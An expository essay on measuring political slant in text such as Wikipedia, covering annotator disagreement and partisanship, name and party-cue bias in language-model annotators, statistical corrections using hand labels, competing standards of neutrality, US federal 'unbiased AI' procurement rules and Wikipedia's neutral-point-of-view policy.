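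The task is hard because Wikipedia's contributors rarely write anything like "I believe that", and the bias that remains is in words that look ordinary. In one sentence, a writer "claimed" that the American press favours liberal views. The verb casts doubt on him, and an editor changed it to "stated". "Realized" has the opposite effect, because a person can only realize something true. Other words are loaded only for readers who know the dispute. In a sentence about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology", the workers picked "eschew", but the word the editor had replaced was "orthodox", which implies that one side's theology is the correct one.

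Some of the workers' wrong answers may have been reasonable. The editor's choice was also only one person's judgement, and the workers agreed with one another more often than with the editor. Pairs of workers gave the same answer 41% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. The workers had no training as Wikipedia editors and earned 30 cents for ten sentences.

The workers' agreement was about 0.38 on the kappa scale. Aleksandrova, Lareau and Ménard (2019), in *Multilingual Sentence-Level Bias Detection in Wikipedia*, found similar agreement, averaging 0.41 across Bulgarian, English and French, although their annotators had an easier question and more context. The annotators saw an article before and after the edit that removed its neutrality warning, and judged whether sentences deleted or rewritten in that edit had broken Wikipedia's neutrality rules. They judged about half of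 the sentences to be neutral, partly because editors who rewrite a biased passage often change harmless sentences next to it. Agreement was higher, at 0.65 to 0.68, among the three researchers in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), who followed written guidelines to label bias in news about the Israel conflict.

### Random errors shrink a gap, and a shared lean moves zero

Suppose every label is either +1 or −1 and annotators get a fraction $e$ of them wrong at random. Each error flips a label's sign, which on average multiplies every score by $1 - 2e$. With 10% errors, a true gap of 0.30 between two parties appears as 0.24. With 25% errors, it appears as 0.15. Labelling more documents makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct the shrinkage. Random errors can therefore hide a real slant. If there is no true gap, the measured gap is still zero on average.

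Kappa gives a rough estimate of how much annotator error shrinks a measured gap. If two annotators err independently at the same rate $e$, and the two labels are equally common, then kappa equals $(1 - 2e)^2$, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. An error rate of 10% gives a kappa of 0.64 and a factor of 0.8. StancePol's average kappa would give about the same factor, but the formula is only a loose guide there because the labels are three-way and mostly neutral.

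A lean that many annotators share has a different effect. Suppose that a positive score means right-leaning, and that Democratic annotators would score a corpus at +0.10 while Republican annotators would score it at −0.10. A pool that is 70% Democratic and 30% Republican reports

$$0.7 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times (-0.10) = +0.04$$

The slant score can depend on the annotators' party affiliations. Annotators in an all-Democratic pool might agree perfectly that a text scores +0.10, while an evenly split pool would give the same text an overall score of zero. Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't fix this, and kappa doesn't measure it because kappa only measures how much the annotators agree.

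Annotators' political lean affects comparisons between corpora less than it affects individual scores. If the same pool labels two corpora and leans the same way on both, each score moves by 0.04 and the difference between them doesn't change. But a comparison of sentiment toward the two parties' politicians can still be biased, because annotators who favour one party may rate its politicians higher and their opponents lower. The measured gap would then include that preference.

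Annotator pools are often politically unbalanced. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) gives the make-up of two. Of 784 people who labelled news sentences for bias, 44% leaned left and 27% leaned right. The pool behind Luo, Card and Jurafsky's *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) was 46% Democratic and 21% Republican, or close to 70/30 without the independents. The same imbalance appears outside the US in *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a dataset of Dutch news, where nearly half of the annotators placed themselves on the left and about 20% on the right. Its creators suspected that this would affect the ratings but left open how to adjust for it.

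### Do annotators' politics change their labels?

A politically lopsided pool of annotators matters only if their politics affect their labels. The studies suggest that this effect is small when annotators answer a narrow question about what a text states, but can be much larger when they judge how the text comes across.

Luo and colleagues asked 398 annotators a narrow question about short extracts from news articles, 2,050 in all: whether each one expressed the opinion that global warming is a serious concern. Each extract received eight labels, so the researchers could estimate the effect of party while allowing for differences between extracts and between individuals. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to answer "agree", or one or two extra "agree" labels per hundred. The researchers had expected a difference in this direction because they thought people who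 doubt the threat would be quicker to read a sentence as exaggerating it.

The wording of the extracts caused far more disagreement than the annotators' party did. Annotators gave "The global warming debate is over" all three possible labels. An environmentalist could say it to mean that the science is settled, and a sceptic to mean that the scare has passed. Choosing different annotators would not remove this ambiguity, because the sentence contains no clue to which meaning is intended.

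*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) also found that annotators' political party had a limited effect on their labels. Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Party made a statistically significant difference to how they classified a comment's subject, but not to whether they thought the commenter had been vaccinated or regretted it. Even when classifying the subject, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other (kappa 0.51) as well as either group agreed with independents.

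Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found much larger effects in *Annotators with Attitudes*, which asked people to rate how offensive and how racist posts were. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. More conservative participants tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.37) and less racist (r = −0.44). Political leaning therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people in the racism ratings (0.44² ≈ 0.19). A questionnaire about racial attitudes predicted the ratings better than political leaning did.

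The direction of the effect also depended on the text. Conservatives rated posts with swearwords as more offensive than liberals did (a correlation of 0.17). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives gave higher ratings for both offensiveness and racism to posts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. A lean that annotators share is therefore hard to correct, because an adjustment that reduces the error on one subject could increase it on another.

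Sap and colleagues studied offensiveness rather than slant, though, and their design probably increased disagreement. They wanted people's own reactions, so they didn't define an offensive or racist post. They note that annotators who follow detailed definitions might vary less. Sentiment labels for politicians probably fall between the two cases, since whether a sentence is flattering depends partly on the reader, but less than whether it is offensive does.

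A party's name can also affect a label, whatever the annotator's own politics. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos, each attributed to a randomly chosen party or to none. The coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration if it was attributed to the Greens. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The results suggest that the coders relied on the party's reputation when a statement was ambiguous.

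One result doesn't fit this explanation. According to the paper's abstract, coders were less likely to choose the anti-immigration label when a statement carried the name of the populist radical right, whose reputation should have pushed them the other way. Perhaps the statements seemed mild compared with what the coders expected from that party. With only ten coders, the sizes of these effects are uncertain in any case. But because the researchers assigned the parties at random, the differences can't come from what the parties actually wrote. (*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) runs a similar test on language models.)

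This is awkward for target-oriented sentiment, where the annotator has to know whom the label is about. Researchers could replace each name with a placeholder, but "the 44th president" or a mention of a well-known scandal would still identify many of the people.

Judgements of left and right may depend on sentiment. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, studied 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates the leaning of news, had labelled left, centre or right. Articles that were more positive about Donald Trump or the Republican Party tended to be labelled further right, and those more positive about Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton or the Democratic Party further left. Chatterjee calls these effects causal, but the study did not alter the articles' sentiment to test this. Writers on the right do tend to be more positive about Trump, so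 the experts may have labelled the articles correctly. But a neutral report of good news for Trump might also be labelled too far to the right.

### One label or every label?

Most methods need one label per document, so researchers have to settle disagreements between annotators. AllSides settles them through discussion. In StancePol, the more experienced annotator decided, so one person's reading became the correct answer wherever the two differed. Ceron and colleagues tested their left-right classifier on news articles labeled by two annotators with postgraduate degrees, and an undergraduate settled their disagreements. With larger pools of annotators, researchers usually take a majority vote.

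Majority voting is good at removing random errors. If three annotators each get 10% of two-way labels wrong independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and a true gap of 0.30 is measured as 0.28, compared with 0.24 using one annotator. Majority voting also gives each item a single label, which is simple to count and suits questions with a correct answer, such as whether a bill passed.

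Majority voting does badly when most annotators share a lean, because the minority's labels count for less as the panel grows. If annotators of the same party in the 70/30 pool always give a document the same label, averaging all the labels gives a score of +0.04. A majority vote among three randomly chosen annotators per document raises the score to about +0.06, because Democrats outnumber Republicans in 78% of such trios. With 25 annotators per document, it is almost +0.10, the score that Democrats alone would have given.

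Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, argues for keeping every label when annotators make evaluations, such as judging sentiment or tone. She argues that differences between groups of readers are part of what political scientists want to measure, and that a majority label records only the view of whichever group dominates the pool. Her evidence comes from about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political pictures by 5,575 American adults, which she used to train a classifier that predicts which groups will rate a picture more favourably. The groups that differed varied from picture to picture. Sap and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about offensive language, and recommend that researchers publish annotators' attitudes and demographics along with the labels.

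The objection is that much disagreement is just error. Sirotkina accepts that vague guidelines, overlapping categories and careless annotators all produce disagreement that better design can reduce, and that keeping every label on a factual task risks treating noise as a point of view. She also accepts that a single disagreement can come from both error and a difference in viewpoint. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much each contributes in a given dataset, and researchers can't find out unless they know who gave which label.

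Luo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates each annotator's bias and how strongly it affects that person's answers. The model gives each extract a probability for each label, for example 60% "agree" and 40% "neutral". They could still pick the most probable label when they needed a single one, but a classifier trained on the probabilities was significantly more accurate in validation than one trained on single labels.

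Publishing every label with the annotator's politics would let readers take the majority label, or compute a score for each party's annotators and weight the two as they see fit. In the invented example, they would see +0.10 and −0.10 as well as the pooled +0.04. The drawback is the cost of hiring enough annotators. Sap and colleagues' second study used six per post (two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators), and Luo and colleagues used eight per extract. With only two annotators, as in StancePol, researchers cannot separate the effect of politics from ordinary error.

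## Can a language model be trusted to do the annotation?

Researchers use language models as annotators mainly because they cost less than people. At the pace of the student who labelled StancePol, one person would need 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work, to label the 500,000 documents that Ceron and colleagues drew from Dolma 3. Their left-right classifier could label them in about five days. Social scientists have taken up the practice quickly, often without checking the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that tested models as annotators or gave advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 did not discuss validation.

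A language model may have absorbed political slant from the same text it is used to annotate. Nearly every commercial model has Wikipedia in its training data, and Johnson and colleagues warn that this puts the validity of a model's judgements about Wikipedia in question. Suppose that the web as a whole is harsher about Brandt, the invented Republican, than about Alvarez, the Democrat. A model trained on the web may associate Brandt's name with negative text and might then label the neutral sentence "Brandt voted for the bill" as negative. A study using that model would report hostility that isn't in the sentence. Training on slanted text could also hide slant, if a loaded phrase is so common in that text that the model treats it as neutral.

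Models can label news sources from memory. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 news sources and asked for the political leaning of each. GPT-4 declined to rate about two thirds of them, especially the less popular ones. The ratings it did give had a rank correlation of 0.89 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets by examining what they publish. A model that sees a newspaper's name above an article could therefore produce the label expected for that newspaper, whatever the article said. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, cite a 2025 experiment by Park and Kim in which an outlet's name shifted models' labels for an unchanged article toward the outlet's known leaning.

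### The same sentences under 1,319 names

The cleanest test for such associations is to change only the name in a sentence. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) did this in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, using 450 sentences from European news outlets. Of these, 150 were positive about the politician they mentioned, 150 were neutral and 150 were negative. They kept only sentences that could be about someone else, which ruled out, for example, one that gave Christine Lagarde's job at the International Monetary Fund. They then put the names of 1,319 politicians, from the far left to the far right, into every sentence and asked seven models for the sentiment toward that person. Across six languages, this produced nearly 25 million predictions.

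The labels varied with the name in all 42 combinations of model and language. Politicians of the left, centre-left and centre received more favourable labels than those of the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern scored +0.12, Donald Trump −0.23, French far-right leader Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Adolf Hitler −0.81.

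To measure how much the name matters, Elbouanani and colleagues use entropy, which is zero when all the labels for a sentence are the same and grows as they become more mixed. If $p_k$ is the share of names for which the model gives sentence *i* the label *k*, the sentence's entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

and the model's inconsistency is the average of $H_i$ over the 450 sentences. Suppose a model labels one sentence neutral for 80% of the names and negative for the other 20%. The entropy is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. If every name gets the same label, it is 0. The maximum, with the three labels equally common, is 1.58.

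Entropy doesn't show which names get the worse label. It would be 0.72 whether the 20% were every far-right politician on the list or a random fifth of it. A model that labelled everything neutral would score a perfect 0, so entropy has to be read alongside accuracy.

Larger models were more accurate but also more biased. In a preliminary test on the French sentences with their original names, the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 0.74 on F1, a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The version with 8 billion scored 0.66. But the larger versions of both Llama and Qwen, a Chinese family of models, were more negative toward the right and far right than the smaller ones, and more positive toward the left. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text. A researcher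 who picks a model for its accuracy alone may end up with a more biased one.

They also replaced each politician's name with an invented one that fitted the same gender, birth year and country. This removed most of the difference between political groups and made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate, which is good evidence that the models' associations with particular politicians caused most of the effect. Some differences remained. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower. The invented name "Vladimir Antonov" had one of the two lowest scores.

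A label that depends on the name may not always be a mistake. An ordinary news sentence leaves some room for interpretation, and a human reader might also hesitate to call a sentence about Hitler positive. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reduced this room by using sentences whose wording alone should settle the label. It tested the names of 984 politicians on 16 openly available models and found the same pattern. In units of the standard deviation of each sentence's scores across names, left-wing and centrist politicians averaged +0.040 and right-wing and far-right ones −0.052. That difference is small for any one sentence, but each politician's average covers thousands of sentences, so on these averages the two groups were almost a full standard deviation apart (d = 0.96).

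### How much of a measured gap comes from the annotator

Suppose a study of real text finds that passages about left-wing politicians score 0.15 higher than passages about right-wing ones. The researchers then swap the names in otherwise identical sentences, using the same model and prompt, and the sentences score 0.05 higher with left-wing names. A third of the gap therefore comes from the annotating model, and the remaining 0.10 comes from the text.

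Even a lean of 0.05 matters, because the averages for different politicians can be so close together that this lean alone would produce a medium-sized d from perfectly even-handed text. Such a lean could have affected Rozado's study of Wikipedia, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the names it was labelling. Elbouanani and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their results don't show how much to subtract from the gap Rozado found.

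The subtraction is rough because it assumes that a name has the same effect in real passages as in test sentences. The effect probably shrinks when a passage is unambiguous. It also depends on the question the model is asked. In the 2026 experiment, far-right politicians scored slightly higher than the others when Elbouanani and colleagues asked models to assess leadership.

### Party names and newer models

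Models also respond to party names, and more strongly than people do. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* repeats Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's experiment with two versions of GPT and two of Llama in place of the ten human coders. The models labelled the same 200 Austrian statements on immigration, each without a party name and under each of four parties' names. By the most cautious estimate, the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made it 15.9 points less likely. The centre-left Social Democrats' name made it 6.7 points more likely, whereas the human coders had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. When the same statistical model is fitted to both sets of labels, the Greens' name makes a "positive" label 22 points more likely for the human coders and about 46 points more likely for the language models.

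In the reanalysed data, the Freedom Party's name also made the human coders more likely to choose the anti-immigration label, as one would expect from the party's reputation. The original abstract reports the opposite.

Using the party's name is a defect when measuring slant, because the label then reflects the party's reputation as well as the words. An annotator who wants to know what the party intends should still take the name into account, since "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" probably means something different coming from the Freedom Party than from the Greens.

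Most of the four models gave nearly the same labels when run again, but agreement among the models averaged only about 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha. A model's consistency across runs therefore doesn't show that its labels are right. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders was 0.68 for statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 for those attributed to the Freedom Party.

Two experiments from 2026 find similar effects when models give opinions instead of labels. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real motions attributed to different parties. In all three political systems tested, GPT-4o-mini was consistently less likely to support a motion under a right-wing party's name. Yeste and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to play 791 invented people reading 1,075 posts by the leaders of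 Spain's three main parties. The model saw each post with no author and under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), the names of the centre-left and centre-right leaders each lowered the score by 0.10, and that of Santiago Abascal, the radical-right leader, lowered it by 0.19. Left-wing characters penalised Abascal most, while right-wing characters penalised Pedro Sánchez, the centre-left leader, most. The role given in the prompt changed how much a name affected the score, so a study's instructions to its annotator may also affect the labels.

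Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and it is hard to say whether the lean has grown or shrunk since. In the 2026 name-swapping experiment, models trained to follow instructions were less biased than base models, but larger models were more biased than smaller ones. Newer Qwen models were also slightly more biased than older ones of the same size. Elbouanani and colleagues left out GPT and Gemini because testing them on that scale would have cost too much. Researchers can afford a much smaller test to measure the lean of whichever model they plan to use.

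### Errors that do not depend on a name

A model can also distort a result by avoiding strong labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) gave three open models tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it according to the reference labels. Two of the models each labeled 43.9% of the tweets as opposing abortion, and the third labeled 27.9% that way, because they labeled many opposing tweets neutral. Asking the models to reason first helped, but the best result was still 13.6 points too low. This error makes a corpus look less political than it is. It also changes the stance score if the model wrongly labels one side neutral more often than the other.

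The choice of model and prompt can lead researchers to wrong conclusions, by accident or on purpose. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models tested, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. Missed differences were more common than false ones. By choosing among the models and prompts after seeing the results, a dishonest researcher could have produced a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and reversed 68.3% of the real differences. The risk of a wrong conclusion was greatest for results near the threshold of significance, so a large gap between parties is safer evidence than a small one.

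### Hiding or swapping the names

The obvious remedy for name effects is to replace each name with a placeholder or, as in the 2025 experiment, an invented name. One advantage of a placeholder is that it doesn't suggest a nationality.

Masking works less well on real text than on selected sentences. Yeste and colleagues removed the three leaders' names, parties and hashtags from the posts, but a post written on behalf of the government could still only come from Sánchez. A simple keyword rule flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one of the three names, and it missed many cases. In a biography, removing every office and scandal that identifies the subject would also remove much of what the annotator is supposed to judge. Masking also doesn't remove a model's bias about policies, so the model might still label a neutral account of a deportation programme as negative.

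Researchers can instead label each passage twice, once with the real name and once with the name of a comparable politician from the other party, and average the two labels. If a name shifts the score by the same amount in any passage, the average name effect is the same for both parties' passages and cancels when they are compared. But many swaps produce false statements. A model may well have learned that Brandt, not Alvarez, wrote the repeal bill, and it is unclear what a label for the false version would mean. Swapping names is therefore more useful for testing an annotator than for labelling a whole corpus.

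### Several judges and outside scores

Another precaution is to repeat the labelling with models from different developers. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) did this for a study that had used GPT-4o to score American news programmes. With the same prompt, Grok gave more extreme scores, Gemini and DeepSeek more central ones, and Llama slightly more left-leaning ones. The main conclusions held with every model. One was that MSNBC and CNN put more effort into criticising Republican positions than into affirming Democratic ones, while Fox News mostly did the reverse, affirming Republican positions more than it criticised Democratic ones.

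Language models do not always agree when they annotate the same text. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), three models each gave a different result for the political leaning of war coverage in the *Guardian* and on the BBC. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four models that rated encyclopedia articles mostly agreed on the direction of bias but differed sharply in strictness.

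Models can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. All seven models in the 2025 name-swapping experiment leaned the same way, although they came from companies in four countries, presumably because they were trained on much of the same web text. Averaging their labels would not remove that lean, just as adding annotators doesn't remove a lean that most of them share. An average of several models' ratings may also differ from human judgement. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between the average of three models' ratings and the average of three people's ratings of how far 100 texts leaned left or right. The test was deliberately hard, using the kind of text on which the models agreed least.

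Researchers can check a model's scores against expert ratings of outlets or politicians. If the model ranks newspapers in much the same order as experts do, it is probably measuring something real. But GPT-4 could reproduce outlet ratings from a web address, so the agreement may come partly from memory unless researchers hide the source. A high correlation also doesn't show whether the model and the experts put zero at the same point, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. Hernandes and Corsi found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's ratings and human ones, but GPT-4's were on average 0.08 points further left, a small shift on a scale from −3 to +3.

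### Correcting the average with hand labels

The most reliable remedy is to have people label a random subset of the passages and use those labels to measure the model's error. This check is needed even when the model is highly accurate. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulated study in which the automatic labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time because the labeling errors were not random.

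Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple correction for an average. Let the model label all *N* passages, and let people label a random *n* of them as well. If $f$ is the model's label and $Y$ the human one, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the model's average label over all the passages, and the second is the average of the human label minus the model's label on the subset. Suppose there are 100,000 passages about each side's politicians, and people label 500 from each set.

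| Passages about | Model's average, all passages | Human minus model, subset | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing politicians | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Right-wing politicians | −0.12 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Gap | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

The model is harsher than people on both sides, but more so on the right, and the correction removes this bias however large it is. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that, because the subset is random, the model's average on it estimates the same quantity as its average on all the passages. The two model averages therefore cancel, apart from sampling error, and leave the human average.

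The model's contribution is precision, and how much it adds depends on how closely it matches the human labels. The 95% margin of error for each corrected average is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{f-Y}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the model's label and the human one, and $\sigma_f$ that of the model's labels. With *N* this large, the second term hardly matters. If the model differs from people by one step on a fifth of the passages, the margin for the gap is about ±0.055. The 1,000 hand labels alone, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would give about ±0.062, so 200,000 machine labels would have bought very little. If the model differed on only 5% of passages, the margin would fall to about ±0.03. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only the likeliest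 label, can also make corrected estimates more precise.

Baumann and colleagues found much the same in practice. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, they wrongly reported a difference in about 10% of the cases where there was none, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a correction. Corrections brought the false positives down to the expected level, but the share of real differences missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher with few hand labels may therefore be unable to detect a modest slant.

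Egami and colleagues show that the correction also requires every passage to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for hand-labeling. Researchers can oversample some passages, such as those that mention obscure politicians, if they weight each one proportionally less. They cannot hand-label only the clear cases, because the model probably makes smaller errors on those than on the rest. The same method can correct a count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents when a classifier misses more of one side.

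The corrected figure is only as accurate as the human labels. If the people who label the subset share a political lean, the correction replaces the model's lean with theirs. They see the same names as the model, so it makes sense to mask the names for them too.

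## Against what standard is slant judged, and what do Wikipedia's rules require?

Judging whether a text is slanted requires a standard as well as accurate labels. A stance score of +0.4 on a carbon tax means that more articles support the tax than oppose it, but an unslanted corpus might not score zero. Researchers have at least four standards to choose from, and the choice can reverse the direction of the measured slant.

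### Four places to put the zero

Suppose 100 articles in a corpus take a side on a carbon tax, which in the United States is mainly a cause of the left. Seventy support it and 30 oppose it, so the stance score is +0.4. Suppose also that 60% of the public supports the tax, as do 80% of the views in reliable published sources. (These are made-up figures.)

| Standard | Score of an unslanted corpus | Slant of this corpus |
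|---|---|---|
| Equal space for both sides | 0 | 0.4 to the left |
| Public opinion | +0.2 | 0.2 to the left |
| Weight in reliable sources | +0.6 | 0.2 to the right |
| Factual accuracy | none | depends on what each article claims |

Equal space is the easiest standard to apply. It needs no poll and no judgement about who is right, so researchers can't build their own opinions about carbon taxes into the zero point. It works badly when the evidence is lopsided. Human activity is warming the climate, and an article that gave half its space to people who deny this would misinform its readers. The result also depends on how researchers define the sides. People who want a carbon tax, people who prefer subsidies and people who would do nothing could each get a third of the space, or the first two groups could share half.

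Whether to tax carbon is partly a question of values, such as how much people should pay now to limit harm later. In a democracy nobody's values count for more than anyone else's, which is the case for judging slant on such questions against public opinion. But researchers have to choose which public to use, because English-language text has readers in dozens of countries, whose opinions may differ. Opinion also changes over time, so an unchanged text could become slanted. And majorities can be wrong about facts. If most people thought that the climate wasn't warming, an accurate corpus would count as slanted.

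Judging slant against the balance of views in reliable sources gives more influence to people who have studied the question. Readers can check the result by following the citations, and what counts as neutral changes as scholars revise their views. But somebody must first decide which sources are reliable. If the chosen newspapers and academics lean left, a text that matches them will also lean left, yet its measured slant will be zero. Expertise also doesn't settle value judgments. An economist knows more than most people about how a carbon tax would affect emissions and prices, but has no special authority on whether lower emissions are worth higher prices.

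Factual accuracy is the best standard for judging slant on factual questions. If the evidence favours one party's account of global warming, reporting this isn't slant, and moving the text toward the political centre would make it less accurate. But no fact settles whether a country should adopt a carbon tax. A text can also be accurate in every sentence and still be slanted by its choice of facts.

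It is sensible to judge claims about warming by their accuracy and to report the score on the tax against more than one of the other standards. If the lean has the same direction under all of them, it is hard to attribute to the choice of standard.

### The US government's standard

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that combines two of these ideas. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to admit uncertainty when the evidence is thin or conflicting. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into their answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily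 find out about them.

The first principle is the accuracy standard and would apply to a question about warming. The second would apply to a question about the carbon tax, but the order doesn't define the neutral point from which to measure slant. A nonpartisan answer could be one that gives each side equal space, one that reflects the balance of public opinion, or something else.

Supporters of the order can argue that any buyer may insist on accurate products, and that the order targets deliberate distortion. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so officials don't have to agree on a measure of slant. The order's weakness is that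 the only ideology it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. These ideas raise partly empirical questions, so a model that accurately reported research supporting one of them might satisfy the first principle and appear to break the second.

The ban on partisan judgements also covers only intentional ones. It seems not to cover a slant that a model picked up unintentionally from its training text, although the general demand for neutral tools might still cover it.

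The order is still in force in late 2026, but agencies apply it in different ways. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), that gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to write the principles into their contracting policies and set up a way for employees to report violations. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director extends it. The Department of Energy applied it to its own purchases in May through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). Hickok (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

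The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since softened the wording. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, its new contract clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond factually. The clause takes effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It still depends on some way of measuring bias, because the government may test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

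The Pentagon has kept the original language. Its October 20 memo calls compliance mandatory and supplies templates for enforcing the principles in contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### What neutrality means on Wikipedia

Wikipedia judges balance by how much weight each view has in reliable sources. Its neutral point of view policy (NPOV) requires articles to represent the significant views in those sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Johnson and colleagues explain the policy for outside researchers. Four of the five work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, so they have a stake in how people judge the site, but their explanation is still a good guide to what the policy requires.

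The rule's section on tone prohibits loaded language, including wording that blurs fact and opinion. For example, calling someone the greatest singer of her age presents an opinion as a fact, while writing that scientists "believe" the Earth is round makes a fact sound like an opinion.

The other part, due weight, requires editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources on the article's subject. The idea that the Earth is flat shouldn't be prominent in the article on the Earth, but its long history justifies an article of its own. Due weight doesn't require a middle position. In an ongoing controversy, editors are supposed to describe the dispute, including the criticism, without resolving it. An article on the carbon tax would therefore give supporters more room than opponents if reliable sources did, and would attribute the arguments to the people who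 make them.

Due weight also applies to whole subjects. Wikipedia would be slanted if editors wrote up one party's scandals and neglected the other's, even if each article were balanced.

Wikipedia's editors distinguish biased sources, which represent a particular viewpoint, from unreliable ones, which misrepresent facts. A government's website may give only the official view of a carbon tax and still be a reliable source for the government's position. Editors may cite a biased source, but they should attribute its views in the text and not give them too much space. A finding that Wikipedia cites left-leaning newspapers therefore doesn't by itself show that editors have broken these rules.

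Since 2018, editors of English Wikipedia have kept a "perennial sources" list, which records their current consensus on sources that come up repeatedly in disputes. A rating can depend on the date, the writer and the subject, so the list does not simply approve or ban outlets. Johnson and colleagues explain that editors consider CNET generally reliable only before October 2020, Forbes only when a staff member wrote the piece, and HuffPost only on subjects other than politics. Editors generally reject posts on X, except for what people write about themselves. Studies that score text by its source miss these distinctions because they give each outlet a single rating.

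When editors rate a source unreliable, citations to it typically stay in articles for about a third as long as before. But only 23% of articles cite anything on the list of rated sources, so for most articles editors have to judge reliability without it.

Biographies of living people have a stricter rule. Editors must immediately remove contentious claims that have no source or a poor one, and administrators can restrict who edits the page. A study of current members of Congress therefore covers an unusually closely policed part of Wikipedia, and its results may not hold for articles about historical figures or policy.

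### How an article can follow the rule and score negative

Suppose Brandt, the invented Republican, stands trial for tax fraud, and reliable sources devote 80% of their coverage of him to the trial and 20% to his work in Congress. An editor following those proportions writes eight sentences like "A jury convicted Brandt on three counts" and two like "Brandt wrote the bill to repeal the estate tax". All ten are neutral in tone. An annotator who rates how each sentence reflects on Brandt would label the eight −1 and the two 0, for an average of −0.8. If an equally careful article on Alvarez, the Democrat, averages 0, the gap is 0.8 in her favour.

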